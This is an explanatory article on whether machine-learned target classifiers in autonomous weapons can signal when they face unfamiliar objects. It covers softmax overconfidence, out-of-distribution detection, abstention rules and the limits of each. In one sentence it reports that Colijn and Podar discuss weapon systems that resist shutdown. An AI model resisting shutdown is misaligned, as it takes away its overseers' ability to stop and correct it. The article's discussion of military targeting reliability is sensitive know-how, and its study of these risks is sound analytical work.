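# Can a learned target classifier in a weapon tell when it does not recognise what it sees?

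## What a target classifier reports, and what it leaves out

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it, though states still dispute the legal wording. According to the ICRC, such a weapon strikes when its sensor measurements (heat, shape, speed, a radar echo) match a *target profile*, a generalised description of, say, one type of military vehicle. The person who activates it therefore does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.

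A weapon can fit the definition without machine learning. Landmines do, as do the automatic guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they find something to hit. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, writes that the vast majority of the AI now in weapons is rules-based, meaning that programmers write the conditions themselves. She adds that significant efforts are under way to bring in neural networks, which learn patterns from large amounts of data. Treaties and deployment norms do not yet distinguish between the two, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). The difference matters a great deal for unfamiliar inputs, because an engineer can read a hand-written rule and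 work out what will satisfy it, but nobody can do that with the millions of numbers inside a trained network.

The weapons discussed here contain a *target classifier*, a trained model that assigns a sensor image or signal to one of a fixed list of object types.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a user sends a loitering munition with an imaging radar to look for tanks. The radar turns echoes into an image of the ground, and software searches the image for patches that might contain an object. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual design to Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. In that design, a fast first pass discards background that plainly holds no target, and a slower second pass removes false alarms caused by natural clutter. Together these passes make up *detection*, and they leave a small image that probably contains a vehicle.

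The target classifier then takes the small image and returns a type, such as "T-72 tank", usually with a number attached. The weapon compares that type with the target profile and checks any other limits its user has set, such as an area or a time window. If everything matches, it engages. Otherwise it holds fire and keeps searching.

Errors can enter at any of these points. The ICRC lists the design of the profile, the accuracy of the sensor, the reliability of the software that triggers the strike and the accuracy of the strike itself. However, the later steps cannot catch a classification error. If the classifier labels a bulldozer "T-72", the comparison with the profile produces a match without any malfunction, because it uses only the label.

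### A label for every input

MSTAR, the best-known public test for radar classifiers, uses a fixed list of ten vehicle types. The US military released its set of radar images in the late 1990s. Going by the plain-language captions in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), the types are two main battle tanks, two wheeled personnel carriers, an infantry fighting vehicle, a scout car, a self-propelled howitzer, a tractor bulldozer, a truck and an anti-aircraft vehicle. Shaya (2026) reports in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that deep networks now score about 99% on the standard version of the test.

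A network trained on that list has ten outputs, so it will label a radar image of an ambulance, or of a tank that entered service last year, with one of the same ten names. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the premise behind this the closed-set assumption: training a model on cats and dogs implicitly assumes that the world contains no other classes.

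The classifier attaches a number, its *confidence*, to each label. To calculate it, the network's last layer first produces one raw score per class, called a *logit*, which can be any number. The *softmax* function then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. The largest of these is the confidence, and people often read it as the probability that the label is right.

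This example uses invented scores from a toy classifier with three classes (tank, personnel carrier, truck). For a tank much like those in its training data, the logits are 5, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which total 158.5, so the share for "tank" is 148.4 / 158.5, or 0.936. The next two inputs are farm and building machines that belong to none of the three classes.

| Object in the image | Logits (tank, carrier, truck) | Softmax values | Label and confidence |
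|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 5, 2, 1 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | Tank, 0.936 |
| Mobile crane | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.402, 0.329, 0.269 | Tank, 0.402 |
| Combine harvester | 1, −2, −3 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | Tank, 0.936 |

The classifier labels all three as tanks. The low confidence for the crane is some indication of a problem, but the output for the harvester is identical to the output for a real tank. The harvester's logits are each exactly four lower than the tank's, and softmax keeps only the differences between scores. Lowering every logit by four multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which the division cancels. The output passed to the rest of the weapon therefore doesn't show that the classifier had weaker evidence for every class on its list.

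Real networks produce both patterns, and the high-confidence one is common because of how they are built and trained. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network's average confidence was 91%.

*Calibration* is how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a classifier is well calibrated, about ninety of every hundred images it labels with a confidence of 0.9 should have the right label. If only seventy do, the classifier is *overconfident*. Calibration depends on the data as well as the classifier, and Valdenegro-Toro warns that good calibration on one data set does not guarantee good calibration on another.

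### Two ways of being unfamiliar

The *training distribution* is the range of objects and conditions, with their frequencies, from which developers drew the training data. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input*, or unfamiliar input, comes from outside that range. The object may belong to a *new class*, a type the network was not trained on, like the harvester. Or it may be a known type under *changed conditions*, such as a T-72 with new camouflage, in snow, or seen from an angle that the training images never covered. The technical literature calls the first case semantic shift and the second covariate shift.

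Researchers disagree about whether OOD detection should also flag known objects seen in changed conditions. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) limits it to finding new classes, because a good classifier ought to cope with a known object in poor light. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the standard civilian benchmark, takes the same view and still counts a blurry dog as a dog. Valdenegro-Toro's definition is wider and includes dogs that look very different from the training dogs. The narrow definition makes sense as long as the classifier copes with changed conditions. When it doesn't, a weapon needs the warning as much as it would for a new class, so "unfamiliar input" is best defined to include both.

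A target classifier often mislabels vehicles when the scene or viewing angle differs from its training images. Shaya trained a network on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types parked in two simple scenes, then tested it on the same types in three cluttered ones. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. In another experiment, 30 of the types had training images at the steep radar angle used in the test, while the other ten had images only at an angle 45 degrees shallower. The network labelled 89.5% of the test images of those ten types as one of the 30, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. Shaya describes this as confident misidentification, but he did not report the softmax values behind the labels, so the experiment does not show how many of the errors a confidence check would have caught.

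Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how hard they are to spot. *Near OOD* inputs closely resemble the training classes, and *far OOD* inputs are plainly different. For a classifier trained on the MSTAR list, a tank of another model is near and a fishing boat is far. The boundary between near and far is not firm. For a classifier of ten everyday things such as birds and trucks, Zhang and colleagues sorted unfamiliar images by content, counting photographs of bottles or apples as near and digits or textures as far. For a classifier with 1,000 categories, they abandoned that method and sorted the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them.

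### From a score to a decision

An *OOD detector* consists of a score and a threshold. The score measures how unfamiliar an input appears, and the detector flags the input if the score reaches the threshold. The simplest score is one minus the confidence. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector flags the crane, which scores 0.598, but not the harvester, which scores 0.064.

A flag has no effect until designers connect it to a response. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, mention human intervention and safe fallback as possible responses, and point out that either one has to be part of the system's architecture from early on. In a weapon, the classifier can *abstain*, which means that it gives no label and the weapon does not engage on the basis of one. It can also *defer*, which means that it abstains and passes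 the decision to a human. Unlike abstaining alone, deferring needs a working communication link and a person at the other end with time to look.

An *unflagged error* is a wrong classification that the system accepts without warning. The harvester is one example, and confusing a T-62 with a T-72 in a typical image is another. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can't be relied on to catch the second error, because nothing about the image is unfamiliar. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting mistakes and detecting OOD inputs as separate problems, though they try the same score on both.

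*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of detector quality in this research. It is the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a confidence score can be useless as a probability and still be quite good for sorting inputs. In the experiment with random noise, average confidence on the noise was 91%, yet confidence still had an AUROC of 0.90 for telling noise from digits, because most real digits got even higher confidence.

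A weapon, however, has to act on one threshold, and *FPR95* measures the detector at a single threshold. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. If 1,000 unfamiliar vehicles pass under a classifier whose detector has an FPR95 of 40%, then 400 of them receive a label and no flag, while the detector also flags one in twenty of the vehicles that the classifier was trained to handle. A lower FPR95 is better. Published figures need care because the convention varies. The first version of the civilian benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), treats the familiar input as the positive case, as in the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat the unfamiliar input as positive, so their figure is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the same under either convention.

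### Unpredictability with a warning, and without one

Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, sums up the demand for predictability in military systems as "AI should do what we expect it to do." A classifier can't meet this demand when it sees something unfamiliar, such as a harvester, because test results on familiar vehicles give no basis for predicting which label it will assign. This matters less in practice if the classifier flags the input as unfamiliar. The weapon's user still could not have foreseen the encounter, but the weapon can hold fire, or a person can look at the image and decide.

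Without a flag, a wrong identification looks exactly like a correct one. The ICRC notes that human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. But an operator has no more reason to stop a strike on the harvester than one on a tank, unless another source of information reveals the mistake. Without that information, people discover the mistake only after the strike, if at all.

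The phrase "known unknowns" tends to blur this distinction, because writers use it in two senses. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, applies it to failures of autonomous systems that people can be sure will occur but cannot anticipate individually. When UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, released the study, he called the failure modes of such systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Valdenegro-Toro uses the phrase for cases that the model itself can mark as unknown, and calls the rest unknown unknowns. If a model classifies a harvester as a tank without marking it as unknown, the case is a known unknown in Holland Michel's sense and an unknown unknown in Valdenegro-Toro's. A ministry can therefore know that its weapon will meet such objects and still get no signal from the model when it does.

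Which kind of unpredictability the harvester causes depends on the score and on where the designers put the threshold. A stricter threshold turns some unflagged errors into flagged ones, but it also makes the weapon hold fire on more of the tanks it was sent to find. At the limit, a detector that flags every input prevents all unflagged errors but also all engagements. A target classifier can clearly signal that some inputs are unfamiliar, so the more useful question is how much of the weapon's unpredictability its uncertainty estimates can flag at a threshold that leaves it usable. Cummings observes that militaries seldom share performance problems, so most of the evidence has to come from theory, civilian benchmarks and a few public collections of radar, infrared and sonar data.

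## Three views on whether a weapon can report its own ignorance

People who work on this problem give roughly three answers. Some engineers think they can build a classifier that abstains when it should, using a decision rule that dates from 1970. Others, drawing on Holland Michel's work on unforeseeable failures, think no part of the system will flag the failures that matter. Many safety engineers would rather rely on limits that hold whatever the classifier outputs, and treat its warnings as one layer among several. These positions overlap, and the article with the clearest case for self-reporting ends with substantial concessions to the other two.

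### Building a classifier that abstains

*Out of Distribution Detection* is an article from the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps the US Department of Defense check AI systems before it fields them. In it, Eric Heim and Cole Frank describe a surveillance system that learned to identify vehicles in the desert. Its users move it to a snowy mountain region, where it starts labelling civilian vehicles as military targets. They write that they regularly meet such problems in their defence work. They want classifiers to flag unfamiliar inputs, so that an autonomous vehicle can fall back on cautious behaviour and an intelligence analyst sees the odd image instead of a label the classifier was forced to choose.

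Hodge and colleagues would make the detector part of the *safety case*, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Before building the classifier, developers would write down a numerical requirement that testers can check, such as a maximum rate of false alarms at a stated rate of detection, rather than just asking for "a robust detector". A defence ministry would then have definite grounds for rejecting a weapon that didn't meet the requirement.

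Engineers in other fields already allow for uncertainty in their designs. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) cite safety factors and design margins, which designers widen when uncertainty is large, and the Kalman filter, a decades-old tracking method that estimates its own error. They take these examples as at least an informal proof that automated systems should be able to assess their own operating limits. Their framework is for machines that plan sequences of actions, such as delivery robots, so it does not transfer directly to image classifiers. They also admit that it is generally hard to tell whether a self-assessment is correct.

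*Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018), whose lead author works at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes what a classifier should report. Suppose the training examples of two classes are plotted as two clouds of points. The classifier should report a strong belief in a class when a new input falls inside that class's cloud. When an input falls on the border, with many examples of both classes nearby, it should report a belief of about one half in each and *low* uncertainty, because the evidence is plentiful and evenly split. When an input falls far from both clouds, it should report almost no belief in either class and high uncertainty.

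In their formula, s is the total number of nearby training examples plus the number of classes. The belief in a class is its number of nearby examples divided by s, and the uncertainty is the number of classes divided by s. With two classes and 50 nearby examples of each, s is 102, each belief is 0.49 and the uncertainty is 0.02. With no nearby examples, s is 2, both beliefs are zero and the uncertainty is 1. An ordinary probability would be 0.5 for each class in both situations, so it would not distinguish a well-understood ambiguity from a complete lack of evidence. Kaplan and colleagues say the difficulty is training a network to produce such counts, which requires deciding what "nearby" should mean for an image.

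### When abstaining is worth its cost

C. K. Chow's 1970 rule specifies when a classifier should abstain. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1, a right label has a loss of 0 and abstaining has a loss of c. If p is the probability that the most likely label is right, acting on that label has an expected loss of 1 − p, so abstaining is better whenever 1 − p is greater than c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of classes, which is to abstain if p is at or below 1 − c and otherwise use the label. With c = 0.05, the weapon acts only on labels that are more than 95% likely to be right. If the probabilities are correct, no other policy has a lower expected loss.

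Choosing c is a moral and military judgement. Setting it at 0.05 treats one wrong strike as being as bad as twenty occasions when the weapon holds fire. Someone who thinks a wrong strike is as bad as a thousand such occasions should set c at 0.001 and the threshold at 0.999. The general form lets c vary with the input, so a designer could demand more certainty near a town. But the simple version counts all errors as equally bad, and in a weapon they differ enormously. Labelling a tank as a truck loses a target, while labelling a bulldozer as a tank may kill its driver. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) adds that in practice people usually don't know the costs.

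*Selective classification*, which does not require a numerical penalty for errors, pairs a classifier with a gate that accepts or rejects each input. For the case where every error counts the same, *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines *coverage* as the share of inputs that the gate accepts and *selective risk* as the error rate among those accepted. A ministry could set a maximum selective risk and ask for the highest coverage that meets it, or fix the coverage and ask for the lowest risk.

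Accepting fewer cases lowers the risk only if the gate rejects a larger share of errors than of correct answers. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) describes a classifier that sorts the spectra of short-lived astronomical events such as exploding stars. It mislabelled 456 of 3,396 test spectra, or 13.4%. When it withheld an answer in roughly the least confident tenth of cases, and on any spectrum that a separate detector scored as anomalous, the error rate among the remaining answers fell to about 9%.

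Some versions come with a guarantee. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in 2017 how to add a gate to a trained deep network so that selective risk stays below a chosen level with high probability. Roughly, the developer sets aside labelled examples, measures the error rate at each threshold, and picks a threshold whose error rate is low enough even after allowing for sampling error. An older theoretical result is stronger, but it assumes that the data contain no noise and that the true labelling rule is on a finite list of candidates. Under those assumptions, a classifier that answers only when all candidates consistent with the training data agree on the label will never be wrong, and its coverage approaches 100% as the data grow.

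Some evidence also suggests that classifiers abstain more often when conditions change. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a civilian system that abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. On images from outside its training conditions, its abstention rate rose from 2.4% to 25.0% for minivans, but only from 5.5% to 7.1% for passenger cars. Its developers took the minivan figure as a sign that the threshold was catching doubtful cases that the classifier would otherwise have mislabelled without warning. The minivan F1 score, which penalises both missed minivans and other vehicles labelled as minivans, fell from 0.91 to 0.72 over the same change. Some of that fall may come from the abstentions, if they count as misses, so the two figures are not enough to work out how many minivans the system mislabelled without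 abstaining.

### What the guarantees assume

All of this mathematics assumes that every input is an independent draw from one underlying distribution, a premise that *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) states in its standard form. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee therefore covers future inputs that resemble the examples the developer set aside, but not Heim and Frank's mountains. The result about never being wrong fails for a different reason when a harvester appears, because no candidate rule on the list can give the right answer.

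Chow's rule has a similar weakness. It is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* calls knowing them impossible in practice. This overstates the problem a little, because the rule depends only on which side of the threshold p falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With two classes and c = 0.2, p values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so a classifier can be somewhat miscalibrated and still abstain at the right times.

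An unfamiliar input can fail even this weaker condition. In the toy example of the previous section, the tank and the combine harvester both had a confidence of 0.936. If the weapon treats confidence as p, it holds fire on both with c = 0.05 and engages both with c = 0.10. No value of c makes it engage the tank but hold fire on the harvester. The true probability that "tank" is right for the harvester is zero, which is below every threshold the weapon might use to engage.

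Advocates of detection reply that designers should measure confidence and unfamiliarity with separate scores. The astronomy classifier sends an ordinary-looking spectrum to a human reviewer if its confidence is low, and a high anomaly score blocks the automatic answer however confident the classifier is. An input like the harvester would pass the confidence check, but the anomaly check might stop it. However, researchers have mostly tested the ability to flag likely errors and the ability to flag unfamiliar inputs one at a time. A weapon would face familiar and unfamiliar inputs mixed together, and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes joint evaluation on such a mixture as more realistic and under-explored.

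### Failures that nobody can list in advance

Holland Michel argues in *Known Unknowns* that an autonomous system performs as it did in testing only if it collects data that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data its developers used. War makes all of these conditions harder to meet. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* quotes his report's claim that the battlefield will always contain more variability than "the limited sample of data on which autonomous systems are built and verified". Some failures are therefore certain, but testers cannot list them beforehand because each one comes from a gap that nobody sampled.

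Popular Science contrasts two errors. If testing shows that a targeting camera might mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to look out for it. If an infrared sensor picks up a cluster of radiators and the system mistakes their heat for people, an error that never occurred in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting is over. The radiators are a harder case for a detector than the snow. Their heat resembles that of people, so a score based on distance from the training images may be low.

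Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, note that the longer a conflict lasts, the less it may resemble the environment in which developers trained the system. Armies change their uniforms, for instance. On testing, they write that "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". Much of their paper concerns dangers that don't arise in a classifier that only labels images, such as systems that resist shutdown, but their point about changing conditions does apply to such a classifier.

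Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe a "known unknowns" paradox about responsibility. It may not be possible to hold anyone responsible for a technical failure that nobody could specifically have anticipated. Yet everyone knows that all autonomous systems fail, and that knowledge may itself be a basis for anticipating harm.

Even if people can't foresee a classifier's failures, the weapon may still be able to report them as they happen, just as a smoke alarm can catch a fire that nobody predicted. The critic needs a further argument to show that the detector would miss these failures.

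### Who checks the detector?

The further argument is that adding a detector for unfamiliar inputs starts a regress. Engineers build the detector from data too. They fit its score to familiar examples, sometimes with a sample of unfamiliar ones added, and choose its threshold on the examples they have. The detector will therefore score as ordinary some inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Engineers can add a second detector to check the first, but they have to build that one from data as well, so no number of detectors is sure to flag everything missing from their data.

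Supporters of detection accept the premise. Heim and Frank write that every method relies on assumptions about what is normal, and that these are often very difficult to verify for all possible changes in deployment. They conclude that probably "no OoD detection method will always detect an unreliable prediction". Hodge and colleagues warn that models may do well on the kinds of unfamiliar data seen in development and badly on new kinds. They also describe a *feature gap*, in which two objects can differ completely in meaning but share a shape or texture, so an algorithm that learns from shapes and textures has little to distinguish them by.

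A detector can also be good at spotting unfamiliar images without being good at judging when a classifier should abstain. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) studied classifiers of fetal ultrasound images, in which the main classifier identifies the anatomical plane in view. Models trained to recognise the type of scanner were better at detecting unfamiliar images, especially when image characteristics had changed, but worse at indicating when the main classifier should abstain, than models trained on the anatomical task. The researchers had expected the same models to be best at both. A plausible reason for the difference is that a new scanner makes an image look different without making the anatomy harder to identify. A weapon with such a detector would hold fire on many tanks it could have identified and still miss some of its own mistakes.

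The reply to the regress is that a detector, like any other safety device, can be worth having without being perfect. Suppose a classifier would wrongly label 100 unfamiliar objects as targets, and a detector misses 20% of them. The detector cuts the unflagged errors from 100 to 20. If a second detector also misses 20%, and its misses are independent of the first one's, only 4 remain, though adding detectors never brings the number to zero.

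That arithmetic depends heavily on the two detectors being independent. If both miss the same 20 objects, the second adds nothing. It therefore matters whether a detector is what Hodge and colleagues' survey calls a *filter* or a *wrapper*. A filter uses features of the classifier itself, which makes it efficient but ties its performance to the classifier's. A wrapper is a separate algorithm that gives its own prediction. The astronomy study shows why a second kind of signal helps. In one group of cases, the networks in an ensemble agreed closely on a wrong class, so looking for disagreement among them would have revealed nothing, and all the detections came from a different signal.

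The reply also depends on a miss rate, and the 20% above was invented. Developers can measure a miss rate only on the unfamiliar objects they thought to collect, while the critic's point concerns the others. The regress therefore leaves the case for having a detector intact, but it considerably weakens the case for trusting any particular figure for the detector's performance, and a ministry would need such a figure to decide how freely to use the weapon. Spazian and colleagues also note that redundancy measures can make a system more complex or weaken human oversight through *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An operator who learns to rely on a warning light may assume the classifier is right when the light stays off.

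### Limits that do not depend on the classifier

Heim and Frank conclude that OOD detection should be "a last line of defense", after rigorous testing, monitors for known failure modes and a thorough analysis of the conditions in which a model is reliable. Hodge and colleagues likewise see detection as one part of a "safety-cage architecture". They complain that some researchers treat "familiar" as if it meant "safe", and point out that a system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the other 1%.

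One argument for outside limits is that they reduce the number of unfamiliar objects a weapon encounters. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, says that airliners, which operate for years, need a great deal of assurance, while a handful of systems used briefly may need less. Suppose a loitering munition inspects 200 objects on each mission, 2% of them are unfamiliar, and the classifier would label a quarter of those as targets without flagging them. On average, that makes one potential wrong strike per mission. If the user cuts the search area to a tenth, and objects are spread evenly, the figure falls to 0.1. To get the same reduction from the detector alone, engineers would have to cut its misses tenfold and demonstrate the improvement on objects they had never seen. However, the weapon would also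 find fewer tanks in the smaller area.

*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* holds that unreliability should affect how, when and where armed forces use these weapons, but that it does not support any blanket conclusion about them. Spazian and colleagues, who stress unforeseeable failures, reach a similar conclusion. They judge that systems that carry out every step of a mission autonomously are in all likelihood "neither technically feasible, militarily desirable nor legally permissible", but that limited autonomy for specific tasks under specific conditions could be feasible and lawful. The ICRC also calls for limits on target types and on the area, duration and scale of use.

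Some of these limits are more independent of the classifier than others. A clock enforces a time limit, and a navigation system enforces an area limit. But a rule such as "engage only tanks" checks only the classifier's label, so the harvester passes if it is labelled a tank. Holland Michel made a related point about weapons restricted to attacking other machines, telling Popular Science that if incomplete data lead such a weapon to target people anyway, "you're back to square one". A restriction on target types helps most when the permitted type is hard to confuse with anything civilian, or when a separate sensor can confirm it.

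Limits on conditions have a similar problem. Engineers call the conditions in which they claim a system is safe its *operational design domain*. A rule might confine a weapon to deserts in clear weather, but something has to check that the weather is still clear, and Hodge and colleagues list OOD detection among the ways to do it. A system can also meet unfamiliar inputs inside its domain. Their example is a traffic-sign reader for European roads. Chinese signs are outside its domain, but the reader may also not know a European sign, either because the sign is rare and appeared in too few training images or because the model failed to learn it even though the data covered it. Similarly, a weapon confined to a small, well-mapped valley can still meet a farm machine that its developers left out of the training data.

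Independent monitors fill some of these gaps. Heim and Frank suggest that an anomaly detector might flag a tank moving at 200 miles per hour. An engineer could write that check by hand, and it would work without knowing why the classifier went wrong. It would not flag a harvester moving at walking pace. Such monitors catch only the failures that somebody anticipated, so the core of Holland Michel's worry remains. The area and time limits reduce how often that worry can come true.

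### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If training could reliably lower a network's confidence on inputs like the harvester, Chow's rule would work much as written and the weapon would have less need for a separate detector. If networks are inherently overconfident far from their training data, the weapon would depend more on a detector, and it would matter whether that detector could flag unfamiliar objects in general or only the kinds its developers had anticipated. By definition, developers could not have anticipated the unforeseeable failures that Holland Michel describes.

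Good results would also have to carry over to military sensors. The figures above that favour abstention come from vehicle images and astronomical spectra. Hodge and colleagues say that fields other than ordinary imagery still lack standard data sets and baselines for comparing detectors. Heim and Frank warn that many defence applications have little labelled training data and must run on small onboard computers. They add that adversaries might design inputs that fool both the main system and its detector, which makes a miss rate measured in peacetime hard to rely on.

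Someone who accepts that all detectors have blind spots might still accept a weapon whose unflagged errors were rare enough. How rare they are depends on the detector and on how often unfamiliar objects turn up. It also matters whether a person can take over. If the classifier can defer to an operator with time to look, abstaining takes a little of that operator's attention, so c is small and the threshold can be strict. If nobody is available, each abstention may lose a target, and the user will be tempted to loosen the threshold. Frequent false alarms add to that temptation because, as Hodge and colleagues note, they slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

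The remaining dispute is about what states should require. A rule that users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects could exclude even a weapon that gives excellent warnings, because a warning comes only after the encounter has begun. A rule that developers must minimise failures, like the one in the US directive on autonomous weapons, leaves more room to count a good detector in a weapon's favour.

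## Why neural networks are confident about things they have never seen

Neural networks may be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs because of how they are trained, which better training would fix, or because of how they compute their answers. The title of *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) sums up the first view. Manchingal (2025) takes the second in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, attributing overconfident predictions to machine learning's inherent inability to manage uncertainty.

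How much training reduces a network's overconfidence depends on what is unfamiliar about the input. Better training has made some recent networks much less overconfident about known objects in changed conditions. Ordinary training does not teach a network to lower its confidence when an object belongs to a new class. Training designed to do this has helped with objects that clearly differ from the training classes, but much less with objects that resemble them.

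### What training rewards

Developers train a classifier on labelled images by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a penalty. The usual penalty, called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the softmax value for the correct class, so it approaches zero as that value approaches one. The penalty is added up over the training images only, so the network's outputs for other inputs don't affect the total.

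Suppose a classifier tells trucks from tanks by a single measurement, x. In the training data, x lies between 0 and 1, with trucks below 0.5 and tanks above. After training, the tank logit exceeds the truck logit by 2x − 1. The softmax value for "tank" is then 1 / (1 + e^−(2x − 1)).

| x | Logit difference | Softmax value for "tank" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the boundary) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 (edge of the training data) | 1 | 0.73 |
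| 3 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 19 | 0.999999994 |

The most tank-like example in the training data gets a confidence of 0.73. An object at x = 3, well outside the data, gets 0.993, and at x = 10 the confidence is within a hundred-millionth of 1. The formula depends only on how far an input lies to the tank side of the boundary, and an unfamiliar object can lie much further to that side than any real tank.

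More training makes this overconfidence worse. If the difference doubles to 4x − 2, every label stays the same but the confidence in each correct label rises. At x = 1, confidence rises from 0.73 to 0.88, and the penalty falls from 0.31 to 0.13. At x = 3, confidence rises from 0.993 to 0.99995, which adds nothing to the penalty because there are no training examples there.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pressure in real networks. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by raising the network's confidence. During one stage of training, one network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its penalty on those images rose. A developer who cares mainly about accuracy would keep training through that stage and accept the worse probabilities.

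### Why confidence grows with distance

A real image has thousands of measurements or more, but many networks behave like this example once an input is far enough from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

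As long as the same units are at zero, such a network only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds constants, so each logit is a linear function of the image. When a unit switches on or off, the linear function changes. The number of on-off patterns is finite, so the network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one set of linear functions in each. This makes the network *piecewise linear*.

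Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a growing factor moves the input outward along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, a straight line can't return to one it has left, so after a finite number of crossings the input stays in the same region. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. The logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so the confidence tends to 1.

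This happens for almost any starting image. The proof requires only that no two classes have logits with identical slopes in any region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. Dividing all the logits by a constant after training doesn't help, because the margin still grows without limit, only more slowly. Hein and colleagues conclude that the problem is inherent in the architecture.

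Radial basis function networks avoid this problem. Each logit is a weighted sum of functions that peak at the training examples and fall towards zero with distance. Far from all the examples, the logits are close to zero, so softmax gives every class nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to find neural networks with a similar guarantee. The theorem doesn't cover vision transformers, a newer design, because they multiply quantities computed from different parts of the image and so are not piecewise linear.

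### Images that a sensor could record

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but sensor values are bounded. Image files store each pixel on a fixed scale, which engineers usually convert to run from 0 to 1. If the sensor in the truck-and-tank example can't report anything above x = 1, the confidence in "tank" never exceeds 0.73. The theorem therefore explains a tendency, but experiments are needed to find out how confident a network is about images that a sensor could record.

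Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, altered images at random, kept the versions that raised a network's confidence, and repeated the process. Fewer than 50 rounds produced images that looked nothing like digits, but that a network trained on handwritten digits classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

They also tested AlexNet, a well-known network trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Altering individual pixels worked less well on this network. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across categories was 21.6%, though 45 categories reached 99%. Images built from regular patterns reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 rounds. These figures show that the problem isn't confined to impossible pixel values. They can't show how often a network would be this confident about something that appeared by chance, because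 the researchers were searching for such images.

Nguyen and colleagues favour the explanation that a classifier trained only to separate classes divides the whole space of images among those classes. The region it assigns to a class may be far larger than the area the real examples occupy, so an image deep inside that region can get high confidence without resembling any of them.

Hein and colleagues measured confidence without a search, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday classes such as birds and trucks. Its average confidence was 0.95 on familiar test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, which contains everyday things from other classes. The last two averages are far too high, since every label the network gave those images was wrong, but they are lower than 0.95, so confidence does give some indication that an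 image is unfamiliar.

### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

The penalty applies only to the training data, so an obvious remedy is to add some unfamiliar images to that data. Nguyen and colleagues retrained their networks with an extra class for the images that had fooled them. When they searched for new fooling images, the ImageNet network's median confidence in them fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. For the digit network, 15 rounds of searching and retraining brought no improvement, even though the extra class eventually made up a quarter of the training set.

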